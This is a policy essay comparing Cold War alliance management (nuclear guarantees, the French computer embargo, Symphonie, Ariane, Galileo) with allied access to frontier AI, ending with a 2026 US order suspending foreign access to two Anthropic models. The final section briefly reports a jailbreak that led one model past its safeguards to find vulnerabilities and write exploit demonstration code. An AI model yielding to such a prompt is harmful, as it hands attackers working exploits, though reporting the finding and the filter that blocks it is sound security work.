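A more ambitious plan, the multilateral force, would have put Polaris missiles on ships with crews from several NATO countries. It was supposed to give West Germany a share in nuclear decisions and less reason to build a bomb. Kennedy suspected that the Germans would lose interest once they saw "how little they were getting for their money", but they turned out to be its last supporters. Britain wanted to keep its own deterrent, de Gaulle thought the plan would tie Europe to Washington, and the Soviet Union refused to sign any non-proliferation treaty that allowed it. The Johnson administration quietly dropped the plan around the start of 1965. NATO later set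 up a Nuclear Planning Group instead, where allies without nuclear weapons could see information and discuss plans but not make decisions.

Miller thinks abandoning the force did harm because it led Bonn to consider nuclear weapons again. The offer of shared control had helped reassure the Germans, so withdrawing it may have done more harm than never making it.

### Did a threat make Bonn sign?

West Germany still had to decide whether to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), Gerzhoy argues that protection alone could not have produced that promise, because an ally in danger can never be sure that its protector will stay and so will want a bomb whatever assurances it gets. On this account, the protector has to threaten to leave if the ally builds a bomb and promise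 to stay if it doesn't, which works only if the ally depends heavily on the protector's forces.

The best evidence for such a threat is a conversation in February 1968. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, told Rainer Barzel, a senior West German politician, that a country that chose its own nuclear weapons would tear the alliance apart and might be destroyed while it was building them. Lanoszka doubts that the warning changed anything. Barzel seems not to have mentioned it in his report to the chancellor, Kurt Kiesinger, who didn't sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty anyway. West Germany had already decided against building its own bomb, and Johnson's government had chosen persuasion over ultimatums.

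His successor, Willy Brandt, became chancellor in October 1969 and signed the treaty on 28 November, mainly because he wanted better relations with Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union would not trust him unless he signed. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had made concessions on inspections and limited the treaty's initial term to 25 years. The Nixon administration mostly stayed out of the argument, and according to an American document, the progress was partly due to an "absence of pressure".

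American threats had not worked well on smaller matters either. The United States wanted West Germany to offset the cost of American troops by buying American weapons, and hinted that it might otherwise withdraw them. In the first year of the 1964 agreement, West Germany paid $267 million of the $1.14 billion it had promised. It knew that a withdrawal would weaken the defence of the whole continent, so the threat was hard to believe.

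Still, some of Lanoszka's own evidence supports a milder version of Gerzhoy's argument. In 1968 Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr warned that refusing the treaty would strain relations with "our protector, the United States". Kiesinger admitted the next year that nobody could hold out against a superpower and that West Germany would have to sign. Both men understood what West Germany could lose by refusing, so its dependence on the United States probably restrained them even if Rostow's warning never reached the chancellor.

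### South Korea

South Korea began a nuclear weapons programme soon after the United States reduced its protection. In 1970 the Nixon administration announced that it would withdraw one of its two infantry divisions, cutting its forces there from 61,000 to about 40,000. President Park Chung-hee called this a "profound shock". He had sent about fifty thousand soldiers to fight beside the Americans in Vietnam, and his government had assumed that American troops would stay in Korea at least until that war ended. In August Vice President Spiro Agnew told reporters in Seoul that all American forces would leave within five years. That month South Korea set up two defence agencies that would explore nuclear weapons, and by 1972 it had a secret programme called Project 890.

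North Korea is the obvious alternative explanation for Park's weapons programme, but he did not start one in January 1968, when North Korean commandos tried to kill him and North Korea captured an American naval ship. American nuclear weapons in Korea also stayed at the same level while the infantry left, so it seems to have been the loss of soldiers that alarmed him. Lanoszka acknowledges that no document directly connects the withdrawal to the bomb, and Nixon's approach to China was frightening Seoul at the same time.

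South Korea had little more than a small research reactor, so it looked abroad for the rest. It hired a French company to design a plant to extract plutonium, signed a contract with a Belgian company for fuel facilities, and arranged to get a reactor from Canada. In December 1974, the American embassy in Seoul reported that the government had decided to go ahead with the first stages of a weapons programme. American officials were already worried because India had tested a nuclear device that year with plutonium from a Canadian reactor.

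President Ford's administration pressed France, Belgium and Canada to withhold their help from South Korea. It told Seoul that the US Export-Import Bank might not finance Kori 2, a planned nuclear power station, and demanded that South Korea ratify the NPT, which it did in 1975. Ford also personally assured Park that the remaining US troops would stay.

It is less clear whether Washington threatened to end the alliance. People who recalled the talks decades later said it did. But according to an account the British ambassador wrote soon after the event, his American counterpart, Richard Sneider, said he had orders to tell Park that America would cut off all economic aid and remove its nuclear weapons from Korea. This threat was severe, though it fell short of abandoning the country. It was also credible, because South Korea was importing more than half its energy by then and needed American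 reactors, fuel and loans.

Jimmy Carter then put the settlement at risk. He had promised in his 1976 campaign to withdraw every American soldier from Korea, and he ordered the withdrawal in May 1977. According to a historian whom Lanoszka cites, Park had told his economic adviser in November 1976 to develop a full nuclear industry "without making much noise". A CIA report in June 1978 found that officials in Korean nuclear research wanted to keep the weapons option open. Carter wanted Park told that a bomb would end the security relationship, but the threat carried little weight because Carter was already planning to remove the troops. He eventually gave up the withdrawal. South Korean scientists continued to break inspection rules into the early 1980s.

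American promises had also been unclear. In 1977 a Korean nuclear scientist suggested to Sneider that the United States could prevent a Korean bomb by giving South Korea the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. Sneider was astonished. South Korea already had that protection, but American officials had never thought it necessary to say so.

South Korea's case is consistent with both Gerzhoy's theory, because Washington combined threats with promises, and Lanoszka's, because Washington had economic leverage over a poor country whose programme had barely begun. Ford's government used all of these together, so the case does not show which mattered most. It does suggest that threats work better while the promise of protection still stands, since South Korea ratified the NPT under Ford's pressure, while Carter's plan to withdraw US troops led to new suspicions.

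### What the statistics add

To look beyond single cases, researchers record whether each country had a protector or foreign nuclear help in each year, and whether it was exploring, pursuing or acquiring nuclear weapons. They then estimate whether countries with protection or help were more or less likely to move towards a bomb, allowing for differences such as wealth and dangerous rivals.

Those allowances are essential because the United States offered guarantees to countries that would have been likelier than most to want nuclear weapons even without an alliance. They faced Soviet, Chinese or North Korean armies, and many had the industry to build a bomb. If 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued the bomb, their rate was 44%. Lanoszka's total of about thirty leaves some 18 among the roughly 130 other countries, or about 14%. That difference alone doesn't establish that American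 protection makes countries want nuclear weapons.

*Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) found that, controlling for other factors, security guarantees make their recipients significantly less inclined to seek nuclear weapons. The paper also examines South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. Dan Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* compares alliances with deployments of nuclear weapons and troops on the ally's soil. Reiter found that troops can strengthen a commitment and curb proliferation, which agrees with the Korean evidence. He also argues that a threatened state may turn down foreign nuclear weapons, as de Gaulle did, because it fears being dragged into a war.

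The wording of a treaty seems to matter as well. Narang found in *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* that allies with more precise agreements and closer military integration spent less on defence and were less likely to pursue the bomb. Snyder's theory predicts this, but the same pattern would appear if a protector wrote its most detailed treaties with the allies it already trusted.

Other studies have found smaller effects. Lanoszka cites one in which protected and unprotected states were about equally likely to have a weapons programme, although protected states were less likely to take it further. Another study, which tested many earlier findings together, found only a weak connection between alliances and proliferation.

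The answer depends partly on what counts as a nuclear weapons programme. Lanoszka complains that standard datasets include Indonesia because of what its leaders said, but leave out West Germany, Italy and Japan. All three had American guarantees, so omitting them makes protection look more effective than it was. An early draft of Narang's paper counted South Korea and Taiwan as allies whose alliances kept them from pursuing nuclear weapons, but Lanoszka's table gives dates for weapons work in both.

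The evidence also rests on very few cases, since only two American treaty allies have built bombs. If de Gaulle had kept the joint project with West Germany and Italy, there might have been four, and that one decision would have greatly changed any estimate based on these cases. Thousands of rows of data don't solve this, because most of them describe countries where nothing happened.

Phillips argues in *Securing guarantees* that a country's nuclear efforts can also lead a great power to strengthen its commitment. A researcher who sees a strong guarantee and an abandoned programme may therefore credit the guarantee for the abandonment, even though the programme persuaded the protector to offer it. South Korea's leaders, for example, got firmer assurances from President Ford after Washington discovered their nuclear weapons programme.

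### Does technical help spread the bomb?

At first glance, civil nuclear aid has a worse record than security guarantees. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined agreements under which one country helps another with peaceful nuclear technology. He found that recipients were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk, and he concluded that no nuclear assistance is proliferation-proof. Aid raises the risk because it makes a weapons programme easier. Scientists who learn to run a reactor gain some of the knowledge needed to build a bomb, and a government that later feels threatened can draw on it.

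In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Kroenig studied a narrower kind of help he calls sensitive assistance, which means help designing a weapon, supplies of bomb-grade material, or plants that can produce that material. He found that this assistance is an important cause of proliferation. His clearest example, in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), is France, which gave Israel this kind of help from 1959 to 1965. Israel had probably built its first weapon by 1967.

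The two findings support different policies, since a supplier that accepted only Kroenig's could keep exporting ordinary reactors. In *Correspondence* (2010), Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues responded to Fuhrmann's article in the same journal. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's 2014 study of aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency found a higher risk of weapons programmes among countries that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, meaning the preparation and processing of reactor fuel. This result is closer to Kroenig's.

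Civil nuclear aid can also hinder a weapons program. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* accepts that power reactors give a country useful skills, but argues that they also make a secret weapons program easier to detect and give the country more to lose from sanctions. South Korea is an example of both effects. Hymans (2011), who studied Yugoslavia, argues that civil cooperation can seriously hamper a developing country's weapons work because it gives scientists more power over their careers, and some use their foreign contacts to leave.

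All these results are hard to interpret because suppliers don't choose recipients at random. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, examined more than 2,000 agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries give civil nuclear aid to their allies, to the enemies of their enemies, and to fellow democracies. A country with a powerful enemy may have wanted a bomb before it received any help. The problem is worse for sensitive assistance. Kroenig himself found that suppliers tend to give it where a new nuclear power would constrain one of their enemies, so they choose recipients that are likely to use it to build a bomb, as France did with Israel.

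### Protection lowers demand, know-how raises supply

Together, the studies suggest that protection makes an ally want a bomb less, while know-how makes it better able to build one. The individual cases support part of this.

| Country | American protection | Technical means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Treaty and large forces, which its leaders sometimes doubted | Advanced civil industry | No bomb |
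| Japan | Treaty and large forces, which its leaders doubted more after China's 1964 test | Growing civil industry, with enrichment research | No bomb |
| South Korea | Treaty, but the United States cut its troops by a third | Small reactor, with foreign plants on order | Programme stopped in the mid-1970s |
| France | Treaty, but de Gaulle distrusted it | Strong physics, little foreign help before 1960 | Bomb in 1960 |
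| Israel | No treaty | French sensitive assistance | Bomb by about 1967 |

West Germany and Japan show that a country can have plenty of nuclear know-how without building a bomb. The political scientist George Quester estimated in 1970 that West German power stations would, within several years, be able to produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year. West Germany could have built weapons much faster than France had, but never did. Its know-how still gave it the option to build them, whatever the United States promised.

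France managed with little help because it had its own scientists and was willing to pay. Help probably mattered more to Israel, a small country, and the lack of it probably mattered more to South Korea. Monteiro and Debs (2014) similarly argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* that a state needs both willingness and opportunity. It must face a serious threat that no reliable ally covers, and it must be strong enough to get through the dangerous years before it has a bomb. Miller objects that this account cannot explain West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons, since the United States plainly shared its fear of the Soviet Union and had an army there. A state's willingness seems to depend on how long it expects an ally's protection to last, as well as on how good that protection is today.

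South Korea shows why the rule is too simple. American civil technology was teaching its engineers useful skills, but it was also what Washington threatened to withhold. The supplier's leverage depends on whether the recipient keeps the help or has to go on receiving it. A supplier can stop sending reactor fuel, spare parts and loans, but it cannot take back a method for extracting plutonium once a scientist has learned it.

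American negotiators have sometimes built this distinction into their agreements. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes a "Gold Standard", under which a country receives civil nuclear cooperation but gives up the right to make nuclear fuel, the part of the technology that would bring it closest to a bomb. The United Arab Emirates accepted these terms in 2009, and Taiwan did so later.

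### Where AI access fits

A promise of continued access to frontier models is the closest thing in AI to a security guarantee, because it assures allies that they won't have to manage alone.

However, AI has no good equivalent of the troops. American soldiers in Germany or Korea reassured their hosts because an invader would have had to fight them, which would have made it very hard for Washington to stay out. An American company's data centre in Frankfurt commits the United States to much less, because if Washington ordered the company to stop serving Germans, it would lose revenue but no Americans would die. If Lanoszka is right that allies judge their protector by what it has put at risk rather than by what it says, they will trust a promise of AI access less than a defence treaty backed by troops.

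Sharing know-how for training models closely resembles sensitive nuclear assistance, because the ally keeps the knowledge and it shortens the path to an independent system. It may matter more for AI than it did for the French bomb, because few allies now have a base comparable to the one France had. Hymans's argument might also apply. Engineers who learn from an American laboratory may go and work there, so a training programme could leave the ally with fewer people able to build a model.

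Hosted AI access resembles reactor fuel in that the supplier has to keep providing it. The most important difference from the South Korean case is that a national AI model would replace at least some of what a cutoff took away. A bomb would not have run Korean power stations, so Park had nothing to gain on energy by defying Washington. Threatening to cut off an ally's AI access unless it stops building could give it a reason to build, so the kind of pressure that worked in 1975 could easily backfire. Pressure on other things the ally needs, such as chips, would be closer to what Ford did when he asked France and Canada to withhold their plants.

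Handing over model weights fits neither category. The United States never gave its allies finished warheads to keep, and Hatz reports that even some researchers who otherwise compare AI chips to uranium see no direct nuclear parallel to the spread of released weights. Weights would reduce an ally's fear of being cut off, as a guarantee does, but they would also give its engineers something to study, as technical assistance does. Which effect is larger would depend on how quickly the model went out of date and whether the ally expected to receive the next one.

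Rostow's warning to Barzel also has no obvious equivalent for AI. If West Germany had left the alliance to build a bomb, the Soviet Union might have attacked before the bomb was ready. An ally that trains its own AI model today does not face that risk, and it can usually keep its American troops. No ally has signed a treaty renouncing frontier AI, so Washington would first have to explain why a friendly democracy should not have it.

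## Did allies react the same way over computers, rockets and satellite navigation?

We can learn little from the nuclear cases about how commercial motives affect an ally's decision to build, because nuclear bombs have no commercial market. Computers, rockets and navigation satellites had both military and commercial customers, as frontier AI does. The United States led in all three when its European allies set out to build their own. It refused to sell France its fastest computers for weapons work, attached conditions to launching European communications satellites, and gave everyone its navigation signal for free but could degrade it at any time.

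### The computers France could not buy

In April 1964 President Johnson's government adopted a policy of not helping France build nuclear warheads or the means to deliver them. The policy, set out in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964), also covered private companies' sales if they would noticeably affect the timing, quality or cost of the French nuclear force. That year Control Data and IBM announced very large scientific computers, which weapons designers could use to simulate explosions. The French atomic energy commission was interested, but Washington refused an export licence in May 1965, according to Mounier-Kuhn's *Les supercalculateurs* (2013).

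American officials had found the decision on the computers difficult. France also had a request pending for 63 kilograms of enriched uranium under the 1959 agreement on submarine fuel. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Dean Rusk compared the two requests and urged quick approval of the uranium. He wrote that a refusal would hardly inconvenience the French, but they would see it as breaking a firm commitment. No government had promised France the computers, so for those he mainly asked whether blocking the sales would slow the weapons programme enough to justify interfering with trade. He evidently expected breaking a promise to cause more trouble than refusing something new, as the theory of abandonment would predict.

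France was meanwhile losing its own computer industry for reasons unrelated to export licences. Machines Bull, its largest computer maker, was deep in debt. De Gaulle had hoped for a "French solution", but Time's *France* reports that none could be found, and in 1964 he reluctantly let the American company General Electric buy half of Bull for $43 million.

In July 1966 French ministers approved the Plan Calcul, a state programme to create a national computer industry. The American licence refusal probably helped the plan's supporters win an argument they were already making. Some French accounts place the decisive refusal in May 1966, only two months before the approval, but the archive papers cited in *Plan Calcul* (Kuo, 2022) include the minutes of a secret ministerial committee from February 1964, a paper on Bull written days before that committee met, and a July 1965 note on foreign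 investment in French electronics.

The plan's design also suggests that ministers did not mainly want to replace the forbidden machines, since they would then have started with a very large scientific computer. The new national company, Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), was to make medium-sized machines for offices and administration, and Mounier-Kuhn describes its plans for a large one as very vague. In October 1966 the French and American finance ministers, Michel Debré and Henry Fowler, agreed on a compromise that let the civil side of the atomic energy commission buy American computers, but not the weapons division. The civil side took delivery of a Control Data 6600 a year later and a large IBM machine in 1968. The Plan Calcul continued even though the customer whose order Washington had blocked had gone back to American suppliers as soon as it could.

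### What the Plan Calcul bought

The French state promised CII roughly 400 million francs, then worth about $80 million, for its first five years. CII began by making an American computer under licence, then developed its own Iris range and a successful small computer, the Mitra 15. The plan also paid for a research institute, now called Inria, where engineers built Cyclades, an experimental network whose way of sending data influenced the design of the internet.

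CII did badly commercially. IBM could spread the cost of a new design over customers around the world, while CII sold largely to French public bodies. Kuo argues that the government had wanted an ordinary industry but ended up running something closer to a state arsenal, acting as CII's funder, entrepreneur and client at once. In 1973 CII joined Siemens of West Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in a European alliance against IBM. Two years later France left the alliance and approved a merger between CII and Honeywell Bull, as Bull was called after Honeywell, another American firm, bought General Electric's computer business. Time called the original ambition a "chimera" and counted the merger as the second American takeover of a French computer company. But French shareholders kept a majority, and the state continued to subsidise the merged firm.

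Historians usually judge the plan a failure because it didn't achieve its purpose, independence from the American giants, though it did rather well as a research programme. An ally that spent money on a national AI model might likewise end up with good engineers and laboratories but no model that anyone would choose over an American one.

The embargo on computers also did little to stop France from developing a hydrogen bomb, which it first tested in August 1968. France might have succeeded sooner with better computers, but its leaders had given the research little support until 1966, so any delay was not due to the embargo alone.

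In the 1970s, while Washington was secretly helping French missile engineers, the weapons division tried again, ordering a newer Control Data machine, the 7600, after Kissinger hinted that he would be sympathetic. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, a 1975 paper by Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, explains why the order stalled. Officials were still applying the 1964 directive, and IBM, which had obeyed it, was furious that a competitor might not have to. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt saw little basis for Fowler's old claim that the treaty banning atmospheric tests could forbid such sales. Some officials wanted France to sign that treaty or tighten controls on its nuclear exports in return for the computer, but the two advisers doubted that one machine would persuade France to do either.

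Kissinger turned down their proposal to ask for approval of the sale, but by May 1976 he had changed his mind. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, he wrote that refusal would offend the French and might slow their work but would not stop it, since they could try to combine several less powerful American computers they already owned. He now thought the sale might make the French more helpful on nuclear exports. According to the Office of the Historian, Ford and Kissinger had suggested to Giscard at a meeting the previous August that the sale might be possible alongside "a foreign policy success". The embargo had lasted long enough that the United States could offer to relax it in return for something else, though that offer was worth less each year as the French programme advanced.

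### Conditions on a satellite launch

France and West Germany started the Symphonie project in 1967 to build two communications satellites. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* attributed the decision to technological, economic, political and prestige motives, above all the wish to catch up with American aerospace. France also resented American dominance of Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the world's main satellite telephone and television links. AAAR (2014), in a French overview of the project, presents Symphonie as part of France's effort to counter that dominance with regional networks.

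The Symphonie satellites were supposed to go up on Europa II, a European rocket, but its only launch failed in November 1971 and governments cancelled it in 1973. Engineers then had to adapt the satellites to an American Delta rocket, as *The utilization programme for the Symphonie satellite* describes. NASA launched them in December 1974 and August 1975, on the understanding that France and West Germany would use them for experiments and not sell services in competition with Intelsat.

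Washington had been restricting help of this kind since 1965. An internal American memorandum published by the National Archives shows how hard it was to keep the policy consistent. Canada wanted an American launch for a domestic satellite. The memorandum's writer warned that if the Europeans, especially the French, thought the Canadian system would be wholly independent of Intelsat, there would be "no way to deny them" a launch for their own regional system. So Canada, too, had to coordinate its plans with Intelsat.

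American AI developers impose a similar commercial condition in their terms of service, which forbid customers from using a model's answers to train a competing model. Customers who only want to write software will never notice this condition, but an ally that hopes to develop its own AI industry will. Judging by Symphonie, that ally may resent the condition even if its access to the models is never interrupted.

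### Did Symphonie cause Ariane?

In July 1973 European governments agreed to develop the rocket that became Ariane. It first flew in December 1979 and went on to win more than half of the world's commercial launches. The ministers who voted for it could only have been reacting to the policy Washington had been following for years. Many Europeans say American arrogance over the Symphonie satellite produced Ariane, but that doesn't quite fit the order of events, because Symphonie flew a year and a half after the vote.

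They had also been trying to build a rocket since before that policy existed. Britain had abandoned its Blue Streak missile in 1960 and proposed using it as the bottom stage of a European launcher. Several countries founded an organisation to build that launcher in the early 1960s. France put a satellite into orbit with its own small rocket, Diamant, in November 1965. Ariane drew on both the European launcher project and Diamant.

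American conditions mattered more to whether Europe would continue. After Europa II failed, a government could reasonably have concluded that Europeans were bad at rockets and should buy launches from NASA, and West Germany was inclined to think so. France could answer that American rockets would not carry a satellite that competed with American interests, and it could increasingly point to Symphonie as proof. Even so, France won the vote partly by taking on more than 60 per cent of Ariane's cost, in a deal that also gave West Germany Spacelab, a laboratory to fly in the American space shuttle, and gave Britain a maritime communications satellite. Without the American restrictions, France might still have built a launcher, but it would have had more trouble finding partners.

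### Sharing as a way to steer

The historian John Krige argues in *Sharing Knowledge, Shaping Europe* (2016) that the United States used shared technology to influence what Western Europe built. By offering help with a joint civilian programme, Washington could draw in money and engineers that a country might otherwise have put into its own military programme. In 1966, when the European launcher organisation was close to collapse, President Johnson's officials considered supporting it in the hope of diverting resources from France's missiles. The choice of technology also mattered. Rockets that burn liquid hydrogen are good at launching satellites but make poor weapons, because crews cannot keep them fuelled and ready in a silo.

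Krige gives good evidence of what American officials intended, but it is harder to show that the joint rocket diverted money or talent from missiles. France was already developing military rockets, and Diamant had grown out of that work, so France was applying missile skills to satellite launches. France's first silo-based missiles became operational in 1971, the year Europa II failed. West Germany had no comparable missile programme to divert resources from. At most, the joint rocket took up some German money and talent that might later have gone into one, though nothing in German policy at the time suggests that they would have.

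The post-Apollo negotiations were a more ambitious test of whether the United States could steer allies away from building their own rockets. In October 1969 NASA's head, Thomas Paine, invited Europe to join the programme that would follow the Moon landings, including the shuttle. Spending their space budgets on the shuttle would have left Europeans little for a rival launcher. The historian Sebesta describes the talks as painful and controversial. Europeans wanted a promise that America would launch their satellites, but Washington would not give one that covered competitors to Intelsat. NASA also kept reducing the parts of the shuttle system it would let them build, until only Spacelab remained. West Germany accepted Spacelab, and Europe also approved Ariane, its own launcher.

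So the United States offered enough to keep West Germany cooperating but too little to make France give up. A supplier that wants a shared project to replace an ally's own has to accept that the ally will use the shared project to compete with it. Steering an ally away from military work would be even harder with AI than with rockets, because a rocket designed for satellites makes a bad missile, while a general model trained for hospitals and offices can also write code for an army.

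### Why build Galileo when GPS was free?

GPS, the American satellite navigation system, resembles hosted AI access more closely than anything else here, because in both cases the supplier keeps control of the machines. The American military built GPS for its own use and deliberately limited the accuracy of the civilian signal to about 100 metres. President Clinton ended this limit in May 2000, and ordinary receivers immediately became several times more accurate. The improvement was free for Europeans, but it also showed them that one order from Washington could change the service overnight.

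The European Commission proposed its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, in 1999. Its supporters complained that a foreign military controlled GPS and did not guarantee civilian users that it would keep working, which worried those who wanted aircraft and railways to rely on it. They also promised better accuracy and a share of a fast-growing market for European companies. Clinton's decision in 2000 to stop degrading the civilian GPS signal weakened the argument about accuracy but not those about control and industry, and the project continued.

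American opposition became more forceful in December 2001, when Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to NATO defence ministers just before a European meeting on whether to fund Galileo. Some planned Galileo signals would overlap with a new military GPS signal. In a war, American forces might want to jam Galileo to stop an enemy using it, but this would also jam their own GPS signal. SpaceDaily's *US Warns EU Above Galileos Possible Military Conflicts* reports that Wolfowitz asked the defence ministers to pass his concerns to their transport colleagues, who failed to agree on the project that week. Loyola de Palacio, the European transport commissioner, complained publicly that American pressure had grown since the attacks of 11 September.

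Europeans and Washington disagreed about why the United States objected to Galileo. According to The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite*, General Richard Myers, America's most senior officer, insisted that the only issue was security, while President Jacques Chirac warned that Europeans who gave up such projects risked "vassal status". The Commission's reply, in Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo*, called the American move unjustified but said that acceptable technical solutions existed. Washington had weakened its case by also arguing that Galileo was expensive and unnecessary, which has nothing to do with jamming. The transport ministers released the money for Galileo on 26 March 2002, and Times Higher Education's *Green light for Galileo draws cautious American reaction* (2002) reported a softer tone from Washington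 within days.

The security objection was real and fairly easy to settle. Under a June 2004 agreement, Europe moved its signals so that each side could jam the other's without losing its own, and the two systems adopted a common civilian signal. Lewis (2004), in *Galileo and GPS*, says the quarrel began because Galileo would compete with GPS instead of complementing it. Europe had no say in the design of GPS until it was about to launch an alternative.

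Galileo is also a good test of whether a more credible promise slows an ally's programme. In September 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal in the old way. That was much stronger than a presidential statement, because no later president could reverse it without new satellites. Galileo was in serious trouble at the time because the companies that were supposed to help finance it had failed to agree. Two months later European governments rescued it with 3.4 billion euros of public money. The American assurance was about as strong as a supplier can give, but it seems to have made no difference. The United States could still jam GPS over a particular region, but a wish for European industry and autonomy explains the rescue better than fear of a cutoff. The dissertation *Galileo: Power, Pride, and Profit* examines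 the European decisions of 1999, 2002, 2004 and 2007 for this mixture of motives.

Galileo began offering services in December 2016, eight years late. Most new phones now use it together with GPS. When it failed for almost a week in July 2019, few people noticed, because their phones still received GPS. Galileo works as a second source of satellite navigation, which is what an ally wants if it is hedging against losing access to the American one.

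Britain had helped to pay for Galileo, but after it voted to leave the European Union, the EU said Britain would lose unrestricted access to the encrypted signal for governments and armed forces. In 2018 ministers announced a British system, estimated to cost several billion pounds, but they dropped it two years later. Losing access did make Britain start planning its own system, as the theory predicts. But British forces still had military GPS, so being without Galileo would not have hurt them enough to justify the price of a replacement.

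### Why did only two of the efforts succeed?

| | Large computers | Satellite launches | Satellite navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| American terms | Refused for weapons work, sold for most other uses | Conditional on not competing with Intelsat | Free, but Washington could degrade or jam it |
| Europe's plans before the dispute | Ministers already worried about Bull | Joint rocket under way since the early 1960s | Galileo proposed in 1999 |
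| Likely effect of American policy | Strengthened the case for a national industry | Helped keep the rocket effort alive after it failed | Opposition may have helped supporters, and better terms did not stop them |
| Result | CII merged with Honeywell Bull | Ariane led the commercial market | Galileo works, late and at public expense |

Europeans tried to build their own systems under all three kinds of terms. One case of each is too few to tell which kind pushed them hardest, but free access did not stop them wanting to build, and none of the three programmes began only because of something Washington did.

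Whether they succeeded depended more on the technology. Computers improved so fast that CII had to match IBM again every few years, and buyers could easily compare the two. A rocket only has to put the satellite in the right orbit, and a navigation signal can be useful for decades. Ariane was also lucky that NASA had staked its launch business on the shuttle, which the American government took out of most commercial work after the *Challenger* accident in January 1986. Galileo never needed to win customers from GPS, because taxpayers paid for it and a phone can use both at no extra charge.

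Frontier AI is much more like computers in these respects. The leading models change several times a year, customers notice the difference, and an ally's model would have to win those customers from American companies that sell worldwide. An ally that wanted only a backup for essential services would have an easier task, closer to Galileo's, but it would have more reason to fear losing access than Europe had with GPS. The United States cannot switch off the ordinary GPS signal for one user, or even see who is receiving it, whereas an AI developer can refuse customers individually or by nationality.

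Even the successful programs needed constant renewal. Europe retired its Ariane 5 rocket in 2023, before the replacement was ready, and in 2024 the European Union paid the American company SpaceX to launch four Galileo navigation satellites.

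## What did allies do when America cut off two AI models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. The order stood for eighteen days. It is the closest thing yet to a direct test of how allies react to losing a frontier model, but it is a poor test because the models had been out for only three days and most of the allied programmes that people linked to the cutoff were already in preparation.

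### Wider access, with Washington first in the queue

Allies were unhappy about access well before June. In early April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. They used it to scan their own code and found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026), Kerry recalls hearing foreign diplomats complain that at first only Americans could join.

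Anthropic then gave foreign organisations access to the model. At the end of May it told the European Commission that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, would be the first EU body to get it (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)). On 2 June the company announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. It estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times list of 14 friendly countries in the group, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

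The same day, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the models most capable of cyberattacks. A developer would show such a model to the American government up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models the framework covered, using a classified test. The order stated that it gave the government no power to require a licence.

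Allied organisations gained access to Mythos on the same day that Washington claimed first access to its successors. RUSI points out that other governments also review models before release, and that the EU's AI Office can demand access under published law. The American version differs because outsiders cannot see its threshold.

### The directive and the reasons for it

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders. The US government's directive to suspend access to both models reached the company at 5.21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June. It applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff, and did not affect Anthropic's other models (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)). The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality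 right away, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote in his letter that the directive was needed to protect technologies essential to national security. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details, and understood the real concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a prompt that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

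Anthropic obeyed, but said that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model already on sale, and that the same standard would stop almost every new release in the industry. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the Amazon work with other models, several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese firm Moonshot, could spot the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if it is right, the cutoff kept little from attackers, who could have used the Chinese model.

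The two sides settled after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The company also promised the American government earlier access to models and their safeguards, a share of its computing power for testing, and advance copies of its threat reports. It made no similar promises to allied governments, which had lost access to the same models.

The jailbreak explains the ban on Fable 5 better than the ban on Mythos 5. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted users, so a way around Fable's safeguards gave them little new. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) mentions another possible cause, a claim that Anthropic had provoked the White House by sharing a powerful version of a model with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission. If that is true, the directive arose partly from a dispute about sharing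 with an ally. But CFR calls the cause "hotly debated", and the claim doesn't explain why Washington also took Fable 5 away from the general public abroad.

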